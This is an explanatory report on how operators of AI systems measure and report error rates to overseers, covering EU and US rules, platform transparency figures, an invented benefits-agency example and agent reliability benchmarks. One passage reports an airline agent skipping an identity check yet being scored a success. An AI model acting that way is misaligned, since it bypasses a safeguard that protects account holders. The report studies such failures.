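# How operators of AI systems should report reliability and error rates to overseers

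## Who reports on an AI system, to whom, and under what duty

Reporting the reliability of an AI system in use means counting how often it gets real cases wrong and giving the figures to someone outside the team that runs it. Public agencies, lenders and online platforms use AI systems to make or prepare more decisions than anyone could review, so an error rate measured by a known method takes the place of checking every decision.

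A report on an AI system's reliability involves up to three parties. The operator is the organisation that runs the system on real cases. The provider develops the system, or the model inside it, and supplies it to the operator. The overseer is a body entitled to hold the operator to account, such as a regulator, an auditor, a board or a legislature. One organisation can be both operator and provider, as when a platform builds its own moderation software. The EU AI Act calls the operator a "deployer" and uses "operator" for both deployers and providers.

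For years each organisation chose its own form of disclosure. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded that disclosure is less useful when left to the organisation's discretion than when it is standard and regular. It cites Meta, which broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a "new mix". An operator with the same freedom in reporting errors could choose the way of counting that makes it look best.

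### From the case log to a decision

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A benefits agency's AI system decides 100,000 claims a month, of which 5,000 come from people not entitled to the benefit. The system refuses 4,000 claims, 3,000 of them correctly. It therefore turns away 1,000 people who were entitled and pays 2,000 who were not, a total of 3,000 errors, or 3% of claims. The agency does not know these figures at the outset and has to estimate them.

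The agency bases its report on a case log, which records for each claim what the claimant submitted, what the system decided and when, and which version of the software was running. Staff draw some entries at random, and experienced caseworkers decide those claims afresh. The agency counts an error wherever their decision differs from the system's. It then calculates the error rate and its uncertainty, and sends both to its overseer, in this case a benefits inspectorate.

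The inspectorate can let the system continue, restrict it, have the agency correct it, or stop it. A 3% error rate alone gives little help in choosing. Suppose the report also shows that 1,000 of the 4,000 refusals were wrong. The inspectorate could then restrict the system to approvals and send every refusal to a caseworker. Caseworkers would have to review 4,000 files a month, which might prevent most of the wrong refusals but would do nothing about the 2,000 wrong payments. Correcting the system would mean finding the cause of the errors, fixing it and reopening the affected decisions. Stopping the system would return all 100,000 claims to staff, which helps only if staff make fewer or less harmful errors and claimants can bear the delay.

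### What the agency must fix before it counts

A case is the unit that the agency counts, which is one decision, one answer or one completed task. A claimant who applies twice and is refused both times is one person but two cases, so a report has to state whether it counts people or cases.

The reference judgement is the answer treated as correct when someone scores a case. It usually comes from expert review, and experts also make mistakes. If the agency's caseworkers re-decided all 100,000 claims and got one in a hundred wrong, independently of the system, they would mark about 970 correct decisions as errors and miss about 30 real errors. The measured error rate would be 3.9% instead of the true 3%.

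The reporting period determines which decisions the figure covers, but the agency also needs a date on which the count closes, because appeal rulings can arrive months after a refusal. If a ruling can overturn the reviewers' answer, the rate for March may still change in September.

The system version matters because providers update software mid-month. Suppose the agency installs an update after the first 50,000 of the month's 100,000 claims, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The month's total is still 3,000 errors and the average is still 3%, but that average understates the error rate of the version now in use.

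The last item is the denominator, the number of cases by which the agency divides its errors. Suppose 10,000 of the month's claims arrived with incomplete papers and account for half of the errors. If the agency sets those claims aside as "not suitable for scoring", it reports 1,500 errors in 90,000 claims, or 1.7%, instead of 3,000 in 100,000, or 3%, even though its decisions haven't improved.

### Samples, intervals and correlation

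In a simple random sample, every claim from the month has the same chance of selection, and nobody chooses which files to look at. Complaints help find faults, but they can't replace the sample because they over-represent people who noticed an error and had the energy to object, and people paid by mistake rarely complain.

An error rate estimated from a random sample depends on which cases are drawn. If caseworkers review 1,000 random claims and find 30 errors, the estimate is 3%, but another 1,000 might have contained 24 errors, or 37. A confidence interval expresses this spread. Here, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to about 4%, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 errors a month. If caseworkers repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

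Two errors are correlated when one makes the other more likely. If the system misreads the income box on a new version of the claim form, claims on that form will tend to go wrong together. The monthly error rate may be 3% whether or not the errors are correlated, and a random sample of single claims still estimates that month's rate properly. But next month's rate is harder to predict than if the errors were scattered among unrelated claims, because errors from one form could vanish with a repair or double as more offices adopt the form. Correlation also makes a sample less informative when the agency draws its files in batches, for example all from one office.

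### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

If the agency is in the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 applies, and its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations*, a vendor's guide, places benefit-eligibility decisions in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The guide is weak authority, but if it is correct, three of the Act's articles are relevant to the agency's report.

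Article 15 concerns the provider. Under its wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions of use must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The Act therefore requires the provider to give the operator a figure, but it sets no minimum and leaves the metric open. The Commission is only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74* adds that providers should give deployers this information clearly and without misleading statements. The provider may have measured accuracy on cases quite unlike the agency's own claimants.

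Article 26 concerns the agency itself. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, identifies paragraph 5 as a monitoring requirement and paragraph 6 as a logging requirement. A duty to monitor does not by itself require the agency to report an error rate to a regulator. The clearest provision for passing on the agency's data is Article 72, under which the data goes back to the provider.

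The current wording of the AI Act, shown in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale and throughout its lifetime. Deployers "may" supply such data. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it in the system's technical documentation, which is meant to inform national authorities and the bodies that certify systems. The article does not prescribe an error rate or sample size.

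The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Articles 15 and 26 without changing their text. Both had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities that are in service before 2 December 2027 must comply by 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

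The postponement does not name the chapter containing Article 72, so the article's monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as "high-risk" start only in December 2027, so the duty has little practical effect until then.

The monitoring plan is still compulsory, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission no longer has to set a mandatory template and list of elements for it. Instead, the Commission must issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, and the European Union calls that template voluntary in the recitals. The deadline is almost eleven months away, and neither the regulation nor the AI Act Service Desk points to a template already issued. For now, two providers can write monitoring plans that have almost no measures in common.

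The amendments also divide the overseer's job. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the benefits system built on it, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises that company under the Act. The agency stays under its national authority. An authority that suspects the company of an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to answer whether it will act. The national authority might therefore have the agency's error figures in hand and no power over the company that could repair the cause. (Serious incidents follow separate deadlines, which come up later with the speed of detection.)

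### US federal agencies

If the agency were American and federal, its overseer would be the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend and manage. The OMB director's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used to decide applications for critical federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it.

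Before deployment, the agency must test the system, write an impact assessment, and have someone inside the agency but outside the development team review it. If the provider will not give access to its code or model, the agency can send test queries and observe the answers. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance, with periodic human review "where feasible". It must also train the staff who use the output, whom the memorandum calls "operators", and give those affected access to human review and appeal where appropriate. A change that makes earlier evaluations misleading counts as a "significant modification" and requires reassessment, which partly addresses the problem of the mid-month update.

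The reporting duty is looser than the list of practices suggests. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document the practices and be prepared to report them to OMB in periodic reviews, in the annual inventory of AI uses or on request. Vought prescribes no error rate, and agencies may support the expected benefit in their impact assessments with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an agency could comply without sending OMB a percentage.

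An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact AI use that does not comply, and it must have a plan to suspend one that performs poorly. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary. These requirements depend on records being kept and checked. The audit of the US tax agency's AI records, which falls under independent testing, is an example.

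### Online platforms in the EU

Of the three regimes, only the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires the operator itself to publish an error figure. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, providers of intermediary services have had to report on their content moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation systems. Very large platforms and search engines must report at least every six months and undergo an independent audit at least once a year.

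The reports are public, so regulators, researchers and competitors all read the same document. Early reports varied widely in format and moderation categories. The Commission responded with machine-readable templates and common reporting periods, and the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026 (the section on error rates covers their contents). A shared template standardises the format, but it cannot by itself make two platforms apply the same reference judgement. A platform whose reviewers rarely disagree with its software will report a low error rate whether or not the software is good.

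### Correlated errors

None of these duties requires reporting on whether errors occur together. Article 72 comes closest, since monitoring must include, "where relevant", an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. That analysis could reveal a fault passed from one system to another, but it does not cover 2,000 claims that fail because of one form. M-25-21 calls for monitoring that detects unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its data. An agency that did this well would probably find clusters of errors, but it would not have to count or report them as clusters. The accuracy provisions of Article 15 and the European Commission's account of the platform reports do not mention errors that occur together.

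The benefits agency could therefore meet its reporting duties by accurately stating a 3% error rate for the month of the bad update, even though 2,500 of that month's 3,000 errors came after the new version went live.

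## Error rates for decisions

In the invented example, the benefits agency's 3% error rate combines two kinds of mistake, 1,000 wrong refusals and 2,000 wrong payments. The agency can separate them if it sorts the month's 100,000 claims by the system's decision and by whether the claimant was entitled to benefits.

| | Not entitled | Entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
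| Approved | 2,000 | 94,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

### Measures built on the table

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Of 100,000 claims, the system correctly refuses 3,000 and correctly approves 94,000, so its accuracy is 97%. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, which is 3,000 of 4,000, or 75%. Recall is the share of ineligible claims that the system refuses, which is 3,000 of 5,000, or 60%. Prevalence is the share of claims that are ineligible, which is 5%. It describes the claims rather than the system. The false positive rate is the share of eligible claims that the system refuses, which is 1,000 of 95,000, or about 1.05%.

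The same 1,000 wrong refusals therefore affect about 1% of entitled claimants and account for 25% of refusals. The agency could truthfully publish the low figure and a claimants' association the high one. The 1% figure is relevant to someone about to apply, and the 25% figure to someone who has been refused.

An overseer learns little from accuracy when one outcome is rare. If the agency switched the system off and approved every claim, it would make 5,000 errors and still be 95% accurate. Its recall would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it refused no claims. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages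 the success rates on the two kinds of case. The agency's system gets 60% of ineligible claims and 98.9% of eligible ones right, so its balanced accuracy is about 79%, compared with 50% for approving every claim.

Precision and accuracy also change when the mix of claims changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a publicity campaign discourages ineligible applicants, and the prevalence of ineligible claims falls from 5% to 1%. The system still catches 60% of ineligible claims and still refuses 1.05% of entitled people. Out of 100,000 claims, it now refuses about 600 correctly and 1,040 wrongly. Precision drops from 75% to about 37%, while accuracy rises to 98.6%. An inspectorate comparing the two months would need to know the prevalence in each to interpret either change.

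### What eight platforms reported

Reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) contain real figures of this kind. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed the first harmonised reports from the EU's eight largest social media platforms, which cover the second half of 2025. They checked whether the platforms' machine-readable files followed the Commission's instructions and agreed with 630 million "statements of reasons", the records that platforms must file in a Commission database when they restrict a user's content. They did not reassess any content themselves, so the figures below are the platforms' own.

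Here, a "positive" is content that breaks the rules. Precision is the share of content flagged by automated systems that does break the rules, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that those systems flag. The table is sorted from lowest recall to highest.

| Platform | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 0.0015 | 0.8635 | 0.9892 |
| Facebook | 0.5200 | 0.9600 | 1.0000 |
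| Instagram | 0.7300 | 0.9700 | 1.0000 |
| LinkedIn | 0.8700 | 0.9800 | 0.9900 |
| Pinterest | 0.9300 | 0.9600 | 0.9200 |
| TikTok | 0.9380 | 0.9760 | 0.9180 |
| Snapchat | 0.9500 | 0.9400 | 0.8400 |
| X | 0.9865 | 0.9980 | 0.9884 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9996 | 0.9627 | 0.9770 |

Facebook's row shows why a single figure isn't enough. Accuracy is 1.0000, but a recall of 0.52 means that the automated systems missed almost half of the violations. Both figures can be correct if violations are rare enough. The European Commission lists a second round of reports from August 2026, so these figures are a baseline rather than the most recent.

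### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

Taken literally, YouTube's figures for user content mean that its automated systems caught 15 violations in every 10,000. Whether that reading is right depends on whether YouTube measured accuracy, precision and recall on the same items. If it did, the three figures fix the prevalence of violations:

1 − accuracy = prevalence × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

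The left side is the share of all items the system got wrong. Inside the bracket, the first term represents missed violations and the second represents wrongly flagged items. With YouTube's figures, the equation becomes 0.0108 = prevalence × 0.9987, so about 1.1% of items were violations.

A million items would contain about 10,800 violations. The system would catch 16 of them and flag two or three harmless items. Its accuracy would be 98.920%, compared with 98.919% for a system that flagged nothing.

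There is reason to doubt that reading. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms. If automated systems took only a tenth of them, about 2.6 million of those 3 million actions would be correct at YouTube's stated precision. A recall of 0.0015 would then imply 1.7 billion violations among 160 billion items in six months. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) puts uploads to YouTube at over 500 hours a minute. At that rate, 160 billion videos would average about three seconds each. This rough calculation suggests that the items included something far more numerous than videos, such as comments or views, or that YouTube measured the three figures on different material.

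YouTube's definitions would settle the question, but Trujillo and colleagues do not give them. They note that YouTube supplied ranges instead of averages for its automated tools, but do not explain how they converted those ranges to the single values in their table. Google's report for the previous half-year does not help either, because it omits all three measures for YouTube. It instead gives a "violative view rate", the share of video views that go to content that breaks the rules, estimated from reviewers' judgments of a sample of views. Worldwide, the rate was 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14–0.15% in the second.

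The violative view rate is a useful measure of what viewers are exposed to, but it can't be used to calculate recall. It falls when YouTube removes violating videos sooner or when people upload fewer of them. It also depends on what the rules prohibit. Google attributes a slight increase in the rate to stricter rules on gambling content that it introduced in early 2025.

The equation raises doubts about the other platforms too. If each platform measured its three figures on one set of items, violations made up about 1% or less of Facebook's items, roughly 75% of X's and 96% of TikTok's. Nobody would expect 96% of ordinary TikTok videos to break the rules, so TikTok probably tested its systems on material that it already suspected. For Snapchat no prevalence works. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy on the same items could not be lower than about 0.896, yet Snapchat reported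 0.84. (Snap replaced its February report with Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) in April, and Trujillo and colleagues do not specify which version they used.)

Regulators should not rank the platforms on these columns. TikTok's accuracy is lower than YouTube's, but that may only reflect differences in the material each company tested.

### Successful appeals

Counting overturned decisions takes less work than reviewing a sample of decisions again, and operators already have the number. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, of the Oxford Internet Institute, separates such counts from measures of quality. Davy calls the number of removals, complaints or appeals an operational metric, because a platform can read it from its logs. For an evaluation metric, such as precision, recall or prevalence, a person must judge whether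 each decision was right.

Davy's example is Meta's enforcement against nudity and sexual content. In late 2024 the number of actions roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was wrongly removing more content than before, which seems right. But if removals and successful appeals both double, the share of removals that are wrong may hardly have changed, so we can't tell from the logs whether precision fell.

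Appeal results can differ widely from error rates. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people whom the benefits agency wrongly refused appeal and win, while 100 people whom it rightly refused appeal and lose. The agency could report that appeals overturned 5% of its refusals, and a critic could report that 67% of appeals succeeded, but 25% of the refusals were wrong. Both appeal figures also leave out the 2,000 people the agency paid by mistake.

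Google reports that sellers and other users of Google Shopping appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated moderation actions in the first half of 2025, and that 71% of the appeals it closed succeeded. The 71% covers only cases where someone was confident enough to object. The share of all actions overturned is tiny mainly because few people objected, and Google could have lowered it further by making appeals harder to file.

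Groups also differ in how readily they appeal, as Davy notes, so a group that seldom complains can look well served. If a platform starts inviting appeals more openly, its number of overturned decisions will rise even if its moderation stays the same. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. This is good evidence that people use the right to complain, but it doesn't show how many wrong decisions still stand.

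A sudden rise in successful appeals is still worth investigating. In 2019, a group of experts Facebook had commissioned took roughly this position. Davy recounts that they wanted Facebook to publish reversal rates alongside precision and recall for both human and automated decisions.

### Cases on which reviewers disagree

Facebook, now Meta, told those experts that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy calls the reply non-committal and points out that the company already used these measures internally. The objection is still serious, because competent reviewers can disagree about whether a photograph is pornographic or a claimant "lives with" a partner, and precision has no single value if nobody can establish which decisions were right.

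Suppose two caseworkers separately re-decide every claim, and the agency counts a claim as disputed when they disagree. Of the 4,000 refusals, they agree that 2,800 were right and 700 wrong, and they dispute 500. Of the 96,000 approvals, they agree that 1,500 were wrong and dispute 1,000. Precision is then 70% if all the disputed refusals were wrong and 82.5% if all were right. Recall ranges from 53%, if all the disputed refusals and approvals were wrong, to 69%, if all were right.

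Disputes over 1.5% of claims have moved precision by more than 12 points and recall by 16. So Meta had a point about single figures, particularly for recall. But the agency can publish the range instead, which still excludes a precision of 90%. If the range is too wide to be useful, the inspectorate has learned that the eligibility rules are unclear, which better software won't fix.

The objection is weaker still now that Facebook's harmonised report gives a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for automated moderation. Davy's complaint that EU law requires almost no evaluation measures is also somewhat out of date, because the templates now require both figures, though only for automated systems. The 2019 experts had asked for human decisions to be covered as well.

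### Giving some errors more weight

A plain error rate counts a wrong refusal and a wrong payment equally, but few people would consider them equally bad. A wrong refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. Suppose the agency's provider offers a stricter setting that raises wrong refusals from 1,000 to 1,600 and cuts wrong payments from 2,000 to 1,000. Total errors fall from 3,000 to 2,600, and the error rate falls from 3% to 2.6%. But if the agency counts each wrong refusal as five errors, the weighted total rises from 7,000 to 9,000.

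The weight of five is open to challenge, but the choice of setting may not depend on it. The two settings are equally harmful if a wrong refusal counts as about 1.7 wrong payments. An inspectorate that considers wrong refusals at least twice as harmful as wrong payments should therefore keep the current setting, without having to agree on an exact weight.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any weight assumes the two harms belong on one scale. Some ethicists reject that assumption when one harm is a patient's death and the other is a less efficient health service. An operator that publishes only a weighted score makes that assumption on its readers' behalf. If it also publishes the raw counts, readers can apply their own weights or decline to weigh the harms.

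The same problem affects the popular F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The agency's system scores 67%. A system with the two values swapped, at 60% precision and 75% recall, would also score 67% but would wrongly refuse 2,500 people instead of 1,000.

Weighting by severity also requires knowing what each decision was about, which many platform reports leave unclear. *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a brief from the Danish Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, covers the same eight platforms and half-year. It finds that Snapchat put 91% of its moderation decisions into unclear "other" categories, and Facebook 70%. People outside the companies cannot tell which of those decisions concerned threats to life and which concerned spam.

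### Results by group and by language

A system can work badly for one group even when its average error rate is low. Suppose 9,500 of the agency's 95,000 entitled claimants write in a minority language, and the system wrongly refuses 500 of them and 500 of the other 85,500. The overall error rate is still about 1.05%, but the rate is 5.3% for the minority-language claimants and 0.6% for everyone else.

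The DSA requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. Compliance was poor in the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves on LinkedIn, crediting it with figures for 22 languages in one place and criticising it for reporting by country in another.

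Snapchat used countries as a proxy for language, explaining that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. That is reasonable for photographs without words. But a figure for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German, so a system that failed only on the German posts could still appear accurate.

Operators can report accuracy by language, as Google did for Google Maps. For the first half of 2025, Google had people judge random samples of user contributions and treated their judgement as correct. The automated system was right in 88% of cases overall (95% confidence interval 81–92%), 93% for English (87–96%) and 72% for Maltese (64–79%). The intervals for English and Maltese do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between French (88%) and German (89%) is small enough that it could easily be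 due to sampling.

In the same report, Google gave a typical precision of about 99% for Search's webspam filters and a reversal rate of 0.17% for automated decisions on advertisements. Although it looks worse, the 88% figure for Maps is more informative because people checked a sample of everything users contributed, not just the items that the system had flagged or someone had contested.

Reporting error rates by language also requires reviewers who can read each language. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators in the second half of 2025, according to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. Such a platform would have to bring in other reviewers or use translation to publish a trustworthy accuracy figure for Danish.

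An agency can report error rates for every category separately and still miss a problem. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set with the right balance of sexes and of ethnic groups may still contain too few black women to measure how well the system works for them. Each further split leaves fewer cases per group, so an agency cannot check every combination. It has to decide which groups matter most, preferably with the inspectorate and before it sees the results.

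### Cases that the system hands to staff

Many systems decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. This can be good practice, but the system's error rate then covers only the cases it decides. Suppose the agency's system would make 3,000 errors if it decided all 100,000 claims, with 2,000 of them in the 10,000 hardest claims. If it sends those 10,000 claims to caseworkers, it makes 1,000 errors in the remaining 90,000, a rate of 1.1%. The caseworkers get 1,200 of their 10,000 wrong, or 12%. Together they make 2,200 errors in 100,000 decisions, or 2.2%.

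The agency's overall error rate has fallen below 3%, but not nearly as far as 1.1%. The agency could lower the system's own rate further by handing more claims to staff, but this would take more and more staff time. An overseer therefore needs the error rate of the whole process and the share of cases that staff decided. If caseworkers see the system's recommendation and usually click "accept", the agency also has to state whether it counts those claims as human decisions.

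Platforms are inconsistent about which decisions they classify as automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements of reasons as fully automated. X marked practically all of its statements as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X had acted on the content the same day it appeared. The DSA's accuracy figures cover automated moderation, so a platform that changes what it classifies as automated also changes which errors the figures include.

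### Choosing the measures and the threshold

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which means more than the percentage of correct decisions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the Commission's request for technical standards, which defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform its task and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. Annex IV requires the provider to list its accuracy measures, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. A provider could therefore choose recall, precision or another measure, as long as it justifies the choice.

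In January 2026, the European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-2, the standard on accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set out how to select and document measures without fixing acceptable error rates. They think uniform thresholds could not work across uses as different as medical diagnosis and law enforcement. That seems right, but it leaves each provider to propose the criteria by which others will judge it.

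A common proposal is that the system should do at least as well as a person. Suppose caseworkers deciding all 100,000 claims would wrongly refuse 3,000 people and wrongly pay 1,000. They would be 96% accurate, compared with 97% for the system, but they would catch 80% of ineligible claims, compared with 60%. The system wrongly refuses fewer people but wrongly pays more, so whether it passes depends on which error the agency cares about more. It also depends on whether the agency compares the system with its average caseworkers or its best.

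The acceptable error rate also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supports a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower performance. The inspectorate also has to decide beforehand whether the estimated error rate or the upper end of its confidence interval must fall within the limit. If the limit is 3.5%, a sample estimate of 3% is within it, but with a confidence interval from 2% to 4%, the true rate could still be over.

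There is a strong case for letting the overseer choose the measures before the results are in. The EU's Digital Services Act shows how an overseer might choose them badly. Davy reports that the European Commission's 2020 consultation asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and that the final legal list closely resembled those figures. He would instead base the measures on the purpose of the report, using recall to represent users' safety and precision to represent their freedom of expression. He also criticises writing the list into legislation, because measures need revision once people find their flaws. A regulator could fix the measures for one reporting period at a time, so that they are set before the results are in but can be revised for the next period.

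### The fewest figures that prevent a misleading headline

The agency could prevent most misleading headlines by publishing the four counts in the opening table: 3,000 right refusals, 1,000 wrong refusals, 94,000 right approvals and 2,000 wrong approvals. Anyone could then calculate the measures discussed here, apply their own weights, and see that approving every claim would be 95% accurate. Accuracy, precision, recall and a total carry the same information in principle, but four counts from one set of claims can't be inconsistent with each other in the way that the three ratios Snapchat published were.

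The four overall counts can still hide a group that the system serves badly or a large number of claims passed to staff. The agency should therefore report the same counts for each group it agreed on with the inspectorate in advance, and separately for the claims that staff decided. If reviewers disagree about any claims, it should also report how many. If it reviewed only a sample, every count is an estimate and should have an uncertainty interval.

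Wrong approvals are the hardest of the four counts to obtain, because the agency will find the 2,000 wrong payments only if somebody reviews approved claims. An agency that reviews only refusals can report its precision but cannot estimate its recall or accuracy.

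## Reliability measures for agents that carry out tasks

Counts of right and wrong decisions suit a system that gives one answer per claim. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and uses software tools to read and change other systems. Suppose the invented benefits agency gives an agent the work that follows its 4,000 monthly refusals. For each refusal, the agent must record the reason, stop any scheduled payment and send a letter explaining how to appeal. A case is now one whole task. If the agent completes 90% of them properly, it fails on 400 a month.

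If a task has ten steps, and each goes right 99% of the time independently of the others, the agent completes the whole task about 90% of the time (0.99^10 = 0.904). That 90% doesn't show at which step the failures happen, which matters because one failure may change nothing, while another may happen after the agent has stopped a payment but before it has sent the accompanying letter.

Some of the successes may be faulty too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so the task counts as a success, but anyone who guessed the reference could have changed the booking.

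### Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time

Suppose one agent always fails on refusals of joint claims, which are a tenth of its tasks, and completes everything else. Another has a 10% chance of failing on each run of any task. Both fail on about 400 tasks a month. But if the agency runs the same task five times, the first agent will fail either every time or never, while the second has about a 41% chance of failing at least once.

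| Chance over five runs | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes, joint claim | 0% | 59% |
| Five successes, any other claim | 100% | 59% |
| Five successes, claim drawn at random | 90% | 59% |
| At least one success, claim drawn at random | 90% | 99.999% |

The 59% is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times.

Once the agency finds the pattern in the failures that recur on every run, it can send the 400 joint claims to caseworkers and leave the other 3,600 to the agent. Until then, every failure affects the same group of claimants, and running the task again doesn't correct the errors.

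When failures are random, nobody can identify the risky tasks beforehand, but retries work well. A second attempt at the 400 failed tasks should complete 360 of them, and a third should leave about four unfinished. Retries work only if someone notices the failure and the first attempt did no lasting damage. If the agent has already sent a letter with the wrong appeal deadline, a retry sends a second letter that contradicts it.

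*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a Californian group that tests AI models, gives figures for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. It would complete only 34% of tasks five times in a row, and even with unlimited retries it would complete no more than 67% at least once.

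A review by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, includes the share of tasks on which all repeated trials succeed. A trial counts as a success only if it leaves the records in the right state and causes no collateral damage.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the right state. Other researchers had found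 errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its result. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online results page.

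### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at one task end the same way. If p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent with fixed failures scores 1. The agent with random failures would score 0.64 over a very large number of runs, but about 0.71 on average over five, because a few runs will often all succeed or all fail by luck. For the same reason, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs.

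The 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent can score high without doing good work. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. An agent with 79.1% accuracy scores only slightly higher, at 0.81.

Older figures for this measure are not comparable with newer ones. The formula in the preprint gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, and Princeton corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give in *New Paper*, their post about the preprint, predates the correction.

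The corrected formula still doesn't fully separate consistency from accuracy. If the agent with random failures improved from 90% to 99% accuracy on every task, its score would rise from 0.64 to 0.96, although its remaining failures would be just as unpredictable.

The team also compares the agents' actions across runs. All 15 agents are more consistent in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). For the benefits agency, an agent that sometimes stops the payment before recording the reason is harder to audit, and its work is harder to correct if it is interrupted halfway. Cost can also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

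### Robustness

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the agency's agent completes 90% of tasks normally but 72% when staff reword the instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.8.

Most of the 15 agents score close to 1 when tools fail or data formats change. Scores are lower when instructions are reworded, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than changes in phrasing.

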